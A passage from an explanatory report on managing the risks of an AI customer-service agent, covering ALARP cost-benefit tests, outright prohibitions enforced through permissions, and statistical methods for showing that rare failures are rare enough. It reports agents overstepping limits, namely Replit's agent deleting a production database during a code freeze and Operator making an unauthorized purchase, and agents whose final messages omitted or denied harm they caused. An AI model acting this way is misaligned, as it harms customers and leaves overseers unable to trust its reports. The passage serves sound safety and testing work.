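Suppose the company improves the agent until, with the gate, the company loses $2 million once in 20 years. The risk is now barely tolerable. Under ALARP, the company has to consider further precautions, such as having staff phone the customer before every deletion. The calls would cost $20 each, or $100,000 a year, and would prevent half of the remaining catastrophic deletions.

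HSE would first look for established good practice, which settles most cases without arithmetic. If a new technology has none, HSE compares the risk with the cost of reducing it. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the calls, because preventing half of a $2 million loss once in 20 years is worth only $50,000 a year.

The ALARP calculation differs in two ways. First, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* (HSE) subtracts the owner's savings from the cost of the precaution. Suppose the company bears $500,000 of each loss and the client bears $1.5 million. The calls save the company $12,500 a year, so their net annual cost is $87,500, and they save the client $37,500 a year.

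Second, the cost may exceed the benefit by some margin. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a summary of HSE's views from an association of pipeline operators, has a simple formula. A precaution isn't worth taking if

cost / benefit > disproportion factor

For the phone calls, the ratio is $87,500 / $37,500, or about 2.3. HSE has no general rule for choosing the factor. In its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE reports that its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. These factors are meant for risks to life, so the company has to choose its own, and should do so before it sees the ratio. It has to make the calls if it chooses a factor of 3, but not if it chooses 2.

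HSE also expects owners to vary their assumptions, especially when they want to show that a precaution is unnecessary.

| Assumption | Net cost to the company | Benefit to the client | Ratio | Required with a factor of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $87,500 | $37,500 | 2.3 | Yes |
| Losses come once in 40 years, not 20 | $93,750 | $18,750 | 5.0 | No |
| Calls prevent 90% of losses, not 50% | $77,500 | $67,500 | 1.1 | Yes |
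| Each loss costs the client $3.5 million, not $1.5 million | $87,500 | $87,500 | 1.0 | Yes |

The answer depends most on how often losses occur, which is what the company knows least about.

Before spending $100,000, the company should look for a cheaper version of the same check. Suppose only 50 of the 5,000 deletions a year are aimed at a large client's account, whether rightly or by mistake. If staff phone only before those 50, the calls cost $1,000 and prevent the same catastrophic losses, so the company saves money. Phoning before the other 4,950 would cost $99,000 and prevent only minor mistakes, a cost grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A company that considered only the full version of the check would make the wrong decision whichever factor it used.

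The company can't use a shortage of money as a reason to refuse a precaution. ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, holds every operator to the same standard regardless of size or resources. But HSE doesn't require a precaution just because a few unusually careful companies have adopted it. It also accepts that some accidents will happen even when a risk is ALARP.

The gross disproportion test is now in dispute. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, cites a 2011 judgment from the UK's highest court that called the test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". In November 2025, a government-appointed taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed replacing it with a test of proportionality. Nail's law firm isn't neutral, because it had suggested nearly the same test to the taskforce.

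According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), the new test would consider the hazard, the likelihood and scale of harm, the cost and difficulty of the precaution, and whether the precaution might prevent a desirable activity. The test could affect every high-hazard industry covered by the same law. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry and hoped to finish by the end of the year. Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported that some of the promised clarifications on risk were more than 90 days late by late September.

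The dispute matters for close decisions, such as whether to phone before every deletion, where the ratio is 2.3. Phoning before the 50 largest deletions would pass any of these tests.

### Who may accept the risk

The directors can accept a risk to the company's own money, but in the example, three quarters of each $2 million loss falls on a client who had no part in choosing the permitted rate of once in 20 years.

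HSE allows for this by setting the maximum tolerable risk for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them, at a tenth of the maximum for workers. If the company made the same distinction, it would tolerate a catastrophic loss to a client only once in 200 years, and the permitted rate without a gate would be 1 in a million deletions. The factor of ten comes from risks of death, so it is only a rough guide here, but using it is better than treating the client's loss as the company's own.

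The company could also ask its clients whether they accept the risk. A large client can read the estimates, negotiate compensation or insist that the agent never touch its accounts. Under a similar US Department of Defense rule for weapons systems, only senior officials can accept the larger risks, and a representative of the system's users has to agree first. At the least, the company should have someone besides the manager whose budget benefits from the agent approve its risks.

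Consent is much less practical for private customers. Few would read a notice about failure rates, and those with the most to lose may not realize it. If the company has 40,000 customers and the agent sends 50 customers' details to the wrong person each year, each customer's average risk is 1 in 800 a year. Some customers would barely notice a disclosure, but it could put a few in danger. HSE has dealt with a similar problem in gas safety. In the late 1990s, the average risk of death from domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, low enough to be broadly acceptable. But some landlords avoided safety checks and put their tenants at much greater risk, so HSE took enforcement action.

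A limit that seems reasonable to one company can be too loose for society. If 1,000 companies each tolerate one catastrophic deletion in 20 years, their clients will suffer about 50 a year in total. No single company has any reason to consider that total, so a stricter limit would have to come from a regulator, an insurer or the clients.

For some harms, even a very low failure rate may not be low enough. HSE believes that society regards certain risks as unacceptable because the consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood".

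## Deciding which actions to forbid outright

A hard prohibition is a rule never to take an action, whatever the expected benefit. It differs from a permitted failure rate, which accepts that the failure will sometimes happen.

The hypothetical company's directors accepted a catastrophic error in 1 of every 100,000 deletions because the company could survive a $2 million loss. At 5,000 deletions a year, that rate gives about a 63% chance of at least one such loss in 20 years. If an error would instead close the company or kill a customer, the directors need either a far lower error rate or an agent that cannot take the action at all.

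### How small risks accumulate

If each action independently has a chance p of causing the loss, and the agent takes N actions, then

chance of at least one loss = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The table applies this formula to 5,000 actions a year.

| Failure rate per action | Chance of a loss in 1 year | In 20 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.9% | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.5% | 9.5% | 39% |
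| 1 in 10 million | 0.05% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

A loss that closes the company also ends its future earnings, which are easy to leave out when estimating the immediate damage. At the first rate in the table, the company would stay open for an average of 12.6 of the next 20 years. The agent would have to raise annual profits by about 58% to make up for the lost years.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, call an unrecoverable loss "ruin". Their example is a gambler who loses an entire fortune and can't return to the game. They argue that someone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin is certain to be ruined eventually. The risk may seem reasonable as a one-off, but the same reasoning would justify taking it again each time.

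The loss is certain only if the risk continues indefinitely without shrinking much. If the company started with a 5% annual risk and halved it every year, its chance of ever suffering the loss would stay below 10%. The argument is a good reason to consider the whole period of use instead of a single action or year, but it doesn't prove that every risk above zero is unacceptable.

Taleb and colleagues have a second argument, which would rule out even a single exposure. They reason that if ruin lasts forever, the harm is infinite, and so is the expected harm at any probability above zero. No finite benefit can outweigh it, so cost-benefit analysis no longer works. Under their version of the precautionary principle, anyone who proposes an action suspected of causing such harm must therefore first show with near certainty that it is safe.

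They restrict the principle to irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction. They think whether one person should "bet the farm" is mostly that person's own business. For local risks with heavy tails, they recommend rigorous risk management. The company's deletions are local risks of this kind, because even the worst one would harm only the company and its client. A fault in a model that thousands of companies use is less local, though still far from extinction.

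People also disagree about which risks count as ruinous. Taleb and colleagues include genetically modified crops but not small-scale nuclear power. The economist Martin Weitzman thought these crops were much less likely than climate change to cause an environmental disaster, partly because countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature.

The death of one customer is irreversible but local, so the principle wouldn't automatically forbid an action that might cause it. The reason to forbid it is that the company would be imposing the risk on somebody who gains little from it. HSE sets stricter risk limits for members of the public than for workers for the same reason.

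### When nobody knows how large a loss could be

Weitzman's argument for precaution in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) doesn't assume that any harm is infinite. It starts with people who must estimate from limited data how much their future living standards could vary. Even if the outcomes follow a bell curve, the people don't know how wide it is. Allowing for that uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely than under any single bell curve.

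Two quantities then compete. Let y be the size of a fall in consumption, measured on a logarithmic scale. For large falls,

- the probability shrinks roughly as y^−(n + k), where n is the number of observations and k is the strength of prior knowledge
- the value of an extra dollar grows as e^(ηy), where η measures aversion to risk.

An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the product of the two increases without limit, however many observations people have. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is then infinite, a result Weitzman calls the "dismal theorem". Here the heavy tail comes from not knowing the width of a thin-tailed distribution, whereas the infinite averages in the earlier discussion of risk measures came from assuming a heavy-tailed one.

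To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor below which consumption can't fall. The floor depends on λ, the value of avoiding a catastrophe, expressed as a multiple of normal consumption. If η is 2 and the catastrophe has a probability q, Weitzman's model implies that people would give up this share of their consumption to prevent it:

share = qλ / (1 + qλ)

With q at 0.5%, the share is 33% if λ is 100, 83% if λ is 1,000 and 98% if λ is 10,000. The answer depends mostly on λ, and nobody knows which value is right for the end of civilization. Weitzman calls the theorem a "generalized precautionary principle" but recommends judging case by case where it applies. He thinks the only legitimate way around the theorem is strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage.

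Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that the theorem requires very strong assumptions. The tail has to be heavy enough relative to people's aversion to risk, and zero consumption has to be infinitely bad. Under those assumptions, a society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a collision. Weitzman replies to this kind of objection that replacing infinity with an arbitrary limit only produces a very large number that depends on the limit.

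The evidence from climate economics is mixed. *Testing the dismal theorem* examines whether estimates of the damage from carbon emissions have tails heavy enough for the theorem to hold. Results from two of three widely used models didn't support the theorem. Results from the third did at low discount rates, which give considerable weight to harm in the distant future.

Nordhaus also describes a practical test of whether rare events dominate a decision. Suppose a city must decide how far from a geological fault to allow building. It calculates a safe distance for earthquakes that happen at least once in 100 years, then does the same for those that happen at least once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 and so on. If the distance soon stops changing, ordinary analysis is enough, but if it keeps growing, there is no best distance.

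The company can do the same with its agent. For refunds, the answer stops changing almost immediately because no fault can cost more than $80,000. For an email that could contain the whole customer list, the estimated harm may keep growing as the company considers rarer and worse recipients. But unlike climate policymakers, the company can make sure the damage is limited, by removing the agent's access to the list.

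### The value of keeping options open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a reason for caution that applies even when losses are finite and the decision-maker is not averse to risk. An irreversible action removes the option of deciding later with better information. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines the value of that option as the expected result of waiting minus the better of the two results of deciding now.

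Suppose a client seems to have abandoned its account with the company. Deleting the account now saves $100 in storage costs, but there is a 1% chance that the client still needs the history, which would then be worth $8,000. If the company writes to the client and waits 30 days, it will learn whether the client needs the history, but deleting the account will then save only $90.

| Choice | Expected value |
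|---|---|
| Delete now | $100 |
| Keep permanently | 0.01 × $8,000 = $80 |
| Wait, then decide | 0.01 × $8,000 + 0.99 × $90 = $169.10 |

A manager who compared only the first two choices would delete the account. Waiting is better by $69.10, the quasi-option value. But if the client never answers letters, the company learns nothing in those 30 days and loses $10 by waiting.

Quasi-option value is a reason to postpone an irreversible action only while there is something to learn. It supports temporarily prohibiting a new agent's riskiest calls until the company has found out what they do. It also isn't always important. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about the forest's value.

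### Absolute rules and uncertain outcomes

Almost any action has a tiny chance of causing disaster. Even reading a customer's record could start a chain of events that ends in a death, so a rule against every action that might kill someone would forbid almost everything the agent could do.

Taleb and colleagues reply that people don't stay at home to avoid every risk of crossing a road, but they don't cross blindfolded either. Their principle also applies only to ruin that spreads, which excludes most everyday actions. This limit keeps the principle from paralyzing people, but it also means the principle doesn't help a company that wants an absolute rule about a smaller harm.

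Philosophers have studied the same difficulty in moral rules. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) describes a skier about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, but nobody knows whether the skier means to kill them. If killing an innocent person is always wrong, how sure of the skier's guilt must a rescuer be before shooting?

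Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out the possible answers and finds fault with each:

- The rule applies whenever there is any chance of breaking it. A court that must never punish an innocent person could then punish nobody.
- The rule applies only when a violation is certain. It would then almost never apply.
- The rule applies above some threshold of probability. Two actions can then each be allowed although taking both is forbidden.

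The third problem, a practical one for agents, is that a rule can allow two actions separately but forbid them together. Suppose the company forbids any action with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying a client's only records. The rule allows a deletion with a 0.08% chance, and then a second one, but it forbids the pair, which has a chance of about 0.16%. An agent that judged each deletion separately could make 5,000 of them a year and destroy four clients' records on average without breaking the rule.

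The company can avoid this by setting the threshold for a whole year's deletions, as it did with its permitted rate. It also has to decide in advance which possibilities to count together. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that a policy of ignoring improbable events inevitably depends on how one divides them. If the agent has a 0.01% chance of destroying the records of each of 20 clients, each risk is below a cutoff of 0.1%, but the chance of destroying at least one client's records is about 0.2%.

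Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) defends absolute rules using expected utility theory, the standard way of weighing outcomes by their probabilities. A related model of the precautionary principle gives avoiding catastrophe absolute priority over lesser goods. Stefánsson (2024) argues in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that this leads to one of three bad results: circular preferences, paralysis, or extreme importance for the smallest possible difference in value.

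The company can forbid an action instead of a mistake. To follow the rule "Never delete an account worth more than $100,000 a year", the agent only has to look up the account in the billing system, whereas "Never delete the wrong account" would require it to judge each time how likely it is to have the right one. The rule based on account value also blocks some correct deletions. The company still needs probabilities to decide which actions to forbid, but the agent no longer has to estimate them while it works.

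### Stated, trained and enforced prohibitions

A company can state a prohibition in the model's instructions, a developer can train the model to follow it, or the company can remove the tool or permission that the action requires. Only removing the tool or permission prevents the action when the model makes the wrong choice.

Replit's agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025 during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the software. According to Kumar and colleagues, the user had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, but its account still had permission to delete the database. Without that permission, the same command would have produced an error message.

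A rule trained into a model can be more dependable than an instruction, and it also protects customers who forget to write one. In January 2026, Anthropic published the constitution it uses to train its Claude models. Most of the document explains the reasons for the behavior Anthropic wants, but it also contains a few hard constraints, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. The constraints only forbid actions, so the model can always obey them all by refusing. They use a version of Huemer's threshold, applying when the model knows it would be doing something forbidden or thinks this quite likely, and they leave uncertain cases to its judgment.

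Outright prohibitions are better at preventing deliberate acts than accidents. An agent that deletes the wrong account has usually mistaken it for the right one, so a rule against knowingly destroying a client's records would not stop it.

Training a model to follow a rule does not guarantee that it always will. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bypassed the user's confirmation and made an unauthorized purchase. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 for asking before financial transactions, but that score is rounded, so the model could still fail occasionally.

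Even a very low failure rate may be too high for a hard prohibition. If an agent follows a rule 99.99% of the time and has 5,000 opportunities a year to break it, the chance of at least one breach that year is 39%. A company that relies on a stated or trained rule to prevent a call it has decided must never happen is therefore accepting a failure rate that nobody has written down.

Clinton recommends enforcing prohibitions by limiting the actions available to an agent. Administrators of Anthropic's business products can choose which actions an agent has within each connected system, for example allowing it to read and search but not delete. If a company's worst fear is losing its production database, Clinton advises it to "remove the delete verb from the agent's world entirely".

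Clinton adds that the agent will never attempt an action that isn't in its tool list, but this is true only if all its tools are narrow. Clinton warns that an agent with a browser or a command line has more freedom and might delete the same resource that way. The company should therefore remove the tool and also withhold the permission in the system that holds the data. Clinton also advises never keeping "a credential worth stealing" in the environment where an agent runs. At Anthropic, a separate program adds the real credentials to each approved request, so the agent never has them.

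| Kind of prohibition | What happens if the model decides to act anyway | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the instructions | The action goes ahead | The model may ignore or misread the instruction |
| Trained into the model | The action goes ahead | The rule can fail in situations that training didn't cover |
| Enforced by removing the tool and permission | The system refuses the request | Somebody may have configured it wrongly or overlooked another tool |

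Enforcement can fail too, but staff can inspect a list of permissions, and the list stays the same however a customer words a request and whichever model the company uses. Clinton advises limiting what an agent can access instead of relying on the current model's limitations, because the next model may not have them.

Stated and trained rules are still useful where permissions are too crude. The company can stop its agent from emailing strangers, but it can't use permissions to block cruel replies while allowing tactful ones. It can also pair an enforced limit with an instruction, so that the agent tells customers that staff handle the request instead of repeatedly trying a blocked action.

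### What a prohibition costs

If the agent is forbidden to delete accounts, someone else has to do it. Suppose clerks take over all 5,000 deletions each year at $3 each, for a total cost of $15,000. Clerks make mistakes too, so whether the prohibition is worthwhile depends on how their error rate compares with the agent's.

| Who deletes accounts | Catastrophic error rate | Average loss a year | Labor cost a year |
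|---|---|---|---|
| The agent as it is now | 1 in 5,000 | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| Clerks | 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | $15,000 |
| A much better agent | 1 in 1 million | $10,000 | $0 |

Forbidding the present agent to delete accounts saves almost $1.9 million a year, but keeping the rule after the better agent takes over would cost $105,000 a year. The company should therefore set a date to review each prohibition, though it shouldn't lift one merely because nothing has gone wrong. Taleb and colleagues compare that reasoning to calling Russian roulette safe because the last player survived.

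Clinton warns that if security staff refuse requests to use agents, employees will use them anyway, without monitoring and usually without any way to switch them off. An employee who connects a personal agent to the customer database could do more damage than the approved agent could. This is less of a problem if the company forbids only a few calls and allows the rest of the work.

Taleb and colleagues also warn that safeguards added to a system can create new dangers, and that removing the source of the danger is often better. Taking a tool away from an agent fits this advice, but it removes the danger only if nobody needs the action. Otherwise, someone else has to do the work and takes on some of its risk.

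### A rule for choosing

The arguments so far support the following procedure for each call that the agent could make:

1. If the agent doesn't need the call for its job, forbid it. This requires no estimate of probability.
2. If the agent needs the call, and everyone affected could recover from the worst credible loss, set a permitted failure rate. Forbid the call anyway if somebody else can do the work more safely at little cost.
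3. If someone could not recover, try to limit the loss until they could, then set a rate for what remains.
4. If the company can't limit the loss, choose the highest acceptable chance of it over the whole period of use. Forbid the call unless there is convincing evidence that the agent meets the resulting rate.
5. Before forbidding a call that the business needs, compare the agent with whoever would take over. If they would cause the loss more often, look for a way to avoid the action altogether.

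The fourth step will usually end in a prohibition. Keeping the chance of a loss over 20 years to 1% would require the agent to fail no more than once in 10 million deletions. The company makes only 100,000 deletions in that time, so it could never confirm the rate by counting failures in its own deletions.

The customer-service agent's calls come out as follows.

| Call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
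| See a customer's home address | Forbid | A disclosure could cost a life, and the agent can handle most cases without it |
| Change a customer's email address | Forbid | The next automatic notice may send the home address to a stranger |
| Attach a file to an email | Forbid | The agent doesn't need attachments, and one could contain the customer list |
| Send a plain email to the address on record | Set a rate | Each email can disclose at most one customer's details |
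| Refund up to $500 | Set a rate | A fault can't cost more than $80,000 |
| Refund more than $500 | Forbid | Staff can handle the few large refunds |
| Delete a large client's account | Forbid | Staff can handle these requests safely and cheaply |
| Delete any other account | Set a rate | An administrator can restore it if staff check in time |
| Make any call not listed here | Forbid for now | Nobody has worked out what it could do |

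Only the first two prohibitions concern a loss from which someone could never recover. The company could survive the deletion of a large client's account, so the ruin argument doesn't apply there. The company forbids the agent to delete these accounts because only about 50 deletions a year are aimed at large clients, and having staff phone each client and then delete the account themselves costs about $1,150 a year.

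The rule about home addresses will inconvenience more people. A customer who wants to check where a parcel is going will have to wait for a clerk. Clerks can also be persuaded to give an address to the wrong person, so the company needs them to check the identity of anyone who asks. Otherwise, the prohibition will only shift the mistake from the agent to the clerks.

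## Showing that a severe failure is rare enough

Before lifting its rule against letting the agent delete large clients' accounts, the company would need evidence that the agent meets the directors' limit of one catastrophic error in 100,000 deletions. The simplest evidence would be a long series of deletions without such an error.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of the catastrophic error in each deletion, and assume that the deletions are independent. The chance that n deletions all go well is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the company rules out any p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest p that remains satisfies

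(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

highest p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who had never seen a certain complication and might conclude that it never happens. They state the rule for n above 30.

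| Rate the company wants to show | Clean deletions needed | Time at 5,000 deletions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 6 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 60 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 6,000 years |

If one error occurs during the test, the bound is about 4.7 / n, so the company would need 474,000 deletions instead of 300,000.

An agent also has to be much better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 deletions without an error. If its error rate is 1 in a million, the chance is 74%.

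The approval gate from the earlier calculation makes testing easier. If the gate stops 90% of catastrophic deletions, the agent is allowed to request one catastrophic deletion in every 10,000. Showing that it stays within that limit takes 30,000 deletions with no catastrophic errors. The company also has to test the gate, which it can do by planting errors that resemble the agent's real ones. If the gate catches all of 29 planted errors, the company can be 95% confident that it misses no more than 10%.

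Each bound is an upper limit on the failure rate and a poor estimate of it. After a trial of 500 cases with no failures, the limit is 0.6%. Multiplying that limit by a $2 million loss per failure gives $12,000 a case, or $3 billion a year, while even version B of the agent loses only about $2 million a year. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious bounds can backfire in this way when people use them in later decisions. Combining bounds makes the result more pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If the company multiplies a 95% bound for the agent by a 95% bound for the gate, the result is more cautious than either.

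### How far testing can go

Collecting the evidence from live work would take 60 years, but simulation is much faster. If a simulated deletion takes a minute and costs 20 cents, 100 copies of the agent could make 300,000 deletions in about two days for $60,000.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a flight system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be one in a billion. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before failing, and even testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years to produce a failure. The paper makes an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure with a single copy falls to about 16 months.

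The customer-service agent is slow in this sense, and its requirement is much looser. One loss in 20 years is about six in a million per hour, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. They also warn that testers must check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it. In a simulation, software can do this by comparing the final database with the intended one. So the company can run enough trials, provided they resemble the agent's real work.

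Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approach the problem differently. They ask what someone with no prior opinion should expect from a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing:

chance of running for a further time t without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After ten clean years, the chance of another ten clean years is only 50%. The directors accept about a 5% chance of a loss in any year, and this formula requires 19 clean years to reach that level. The rule of three requires 60 because it gives an upper limit for the failure rate, whereas this formula averages over all the rates the agent might have. Both waits are too long for a company that relies on live work alone.

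Good reasons to trust the agent before testing would shorten the testing needed, but they are hard to find. If a developer's last four models all met a similar requirement and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for past successes gives the fifth model a 5/6 chance of meeting it too. Even with both a good record and a long failure-free test, they expect only a modest gain in confidence.

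Fixing each failure as it appears brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults appear first. Littlewood and Strigini report that after 40 failures of a military-style command and control system, its total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. A fix can also introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. If the company changes the agent's instructions after an error, the agent is no longer the one that passed the earlier trials.

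*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, although its drafters recognize how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Running a request once reveals little about a rare failure, but repeating the same request makes the failure more likely to appear. If a confusing request leads to a wrong deletion 2% of the time, one run has a 2% chance of revealing the problem, and 100 runs have an 87% chance.

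Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use repeated runs to predict failures among many more requests than they test:

1. They estimate each request's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's output shows the unwanted behavior.
2. They convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
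4. They extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of requests expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The result is a forecast for the riskiest of the n requests. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, and holds only if the risks follow a certain pattern.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the numbers of requests they tried, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. They also gave models different instructions and had them answer multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but they didn't test agents with tools.

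A factor of ten matters to the company because it is the difference between one loss in 20 years and one in two years. The forecast also depends on only ten scores and assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones. For most of their experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one chosen output directly from the model, which takes much less compute than repeated runs. That method would be hard to use for an agent, because many different sequences of tool calls can end in the same wrong deletion.

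### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make the failure more common and then correct for having done so. They first create an unsafe version of the model by adding a pattern to its internal activity that makes harmful outputs likelier. They sample k outputs from this version and give each one a weight:

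estimated chance of harm = (1/k) × sum of [p(x) / q(x)] over the harmful outputs x

Here p(x) is the original model's probability of producing output x, and q(x) is the unsafe version's. Suppose 50 of 500 outputs from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was a thousand times less likely to produce each of them. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 outputs sampled from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones.

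The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for similar estimates. Angell and colleagues tested it on single text answers from five open models and left agents to future work. The method requires access to the model's internal weights, so a company that rents a closed model would have to ask the developer to run it. The estimate would also probably be much less stable for agents, because their tasks have many steps and the sampling weights for all the steps are multiplied together.

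Their results also show that a few runs can be misleading. They put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B, and in a single run it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 runs of each question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. For one question, the worst of 25 paraphrases raised the chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%, although nobody had designed the paraphrases to trick the model. A company that tests one wording of each deletion request may therefore learn little about other wordings.

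### Dividing a test budget between steps

Tail-Influence Sampling, the method that Bourigault and colleagues developed for estimating CVaR, doesn't need a model's weights. It needs a workflow whose steps a tester can start separately, such as finding a customer's record and choosing which account to delete. The tester first runs a small, equal number of trials of each step. These trials give an estimate of σ, which is how much the random variation in a step affects the estimated CVaR. The tester then divides the remaining trials in proportion:

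share of trials for a step = σ for that step / sum of σ over all steps

If choosing the account has a σ of 3 and finding the record has a σ of 1, three quarters of the remaining trials go to choosing the account.

In CliffWalking, a simple simulated world where a wrong step is costly, the method's mean squared error was 41% lower than when the researchers divided trials by how often each step occurred, and 76% lower than when they ran whole tasks from start to finish. With language models, the first trials sometimes missed a rare outcome, so the step that caused it got too few of the later trials. For two of six models, the error was then higher than when trials were divided equally among the steps. Bourigault and colleagues therefore added a safer version, which bases half of each step's share of trials on how often the step occurs. In financial reviews with six model calls, this version's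 error was 2.4 to 3.4 times lower than with whole runs.

The guarantees assume a fixed list of possible situations and independent trials. The language-model experiments also drew on fixed sets of responses, without live tools. For the company, the method is weakest in the first round of trials. If none of those trials includes a catastrophic deletion, they provide no evidence that choosing the account matters more than writing the reply.

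| Method | What it estimates | What the tester needs | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | The riskiest request among many more than were run | Test requests that resemble real ones | Text answers and multiple-choice questions |
| Angell and colleagues | The chance of a harmful answer to one request | The model's internal weights | Single text answers |
| Bourigault and colleagues | The average of a workflow's worst outcomes | The ability to start from any step | Simulated worlds and language-model reviews without live tools |

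### Tests built from real incidents

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested agents with tools in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds a reported incident offline and adds a control version that lacks only the hazard blamed in the report. They run current models several times in both versions. Ordinary software then inspects the files, databases and sent messages to decide whether harm occurred, because an agent's own account is unreliable. In 77 of 136 sessions where an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash did harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm.

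For example, the Replit deletion reportedly happened because the agent's development work used the same production database as the live service. In the rebuilt version, the agent has to fix a bug during a code freeze, and running the usual tests erases 1,206 production records. Current models erased them in about half of the sessions. In the control, where the tests use a temporary database, the models erased no production records in 15 sessions.

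Wang and colleagues made 108 replications of 96 incidents. Agents built on five current models repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. This suggests the company would learn more from testing its own accounts, tools and records than from comparing models on someone else's test.

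In 51 of the replications, none of the five models did any harm. But each model had only 15 sessions in most cases, and Wang and colleagues calculate that the true rate of harm could still be about 20%. With 30 sessions, it could be 11%. The rule of three gives almost the same figures. These tests can show that a known danger still exists, but they have far too few sessions to show that the rate is as low as 1 in 100,000.

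Detecting a large effect, however, takes few sessions. On the incidents that each model repeated most often, the researchers added a note after every tool output that named the hazard and its consequence. With this note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in one of 40 sessions. With a neutral note of the same length, the five models did harm in 83% to 98% of sessions. The company could use such a test to choose between two warnings, though one failure in 40 is still consistent with a true rate as high as about 11%.

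The company could also use known hazards to reduce the number of trials. Suppose the agent might delete a large client's account by mistake only when it is asked to delete a small customer with a similar name, and the company finds from its records that 1 in 1,000 deletions involves such a similarity. To meet the overall limit of 1 in 100,000, the agent can fail in at most 1 in 100 of these cases. Showing this takes 300 trials of such cases without a failure, instead of 300,000 trials of ordinary deletions.

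The weakness of this argument is its assumption that catastrophic errors happen only in 1 of every 1,000 deletions. To ignore the other 999, the company has to know that catastrophic errors among them are much rarer than 1 in 100,000, and testing that directly would again take more than 300,000 trials. A hard technical limit on which accounts the agent can reach would be better evidence. The 300 trials are still worthwhile, because they can show that the agent is unsafe in a situation the company knows will arise.

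Simulated incidents are also limited because reports often omit the conversation that led to the harm, and some rebuilt situations may differ from the originals in important ways. Wang and colleagues also ran ten of the incidents involving destructive actions in two commercial coding products, Codex CLI and Claude Code. Both repeated one incident in all three sessions and did no harm in the other nine. The researchers' own test software gave similar totals for the same models, which is reassuring, though the check was small.

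### Why clean tests may not predict clean use

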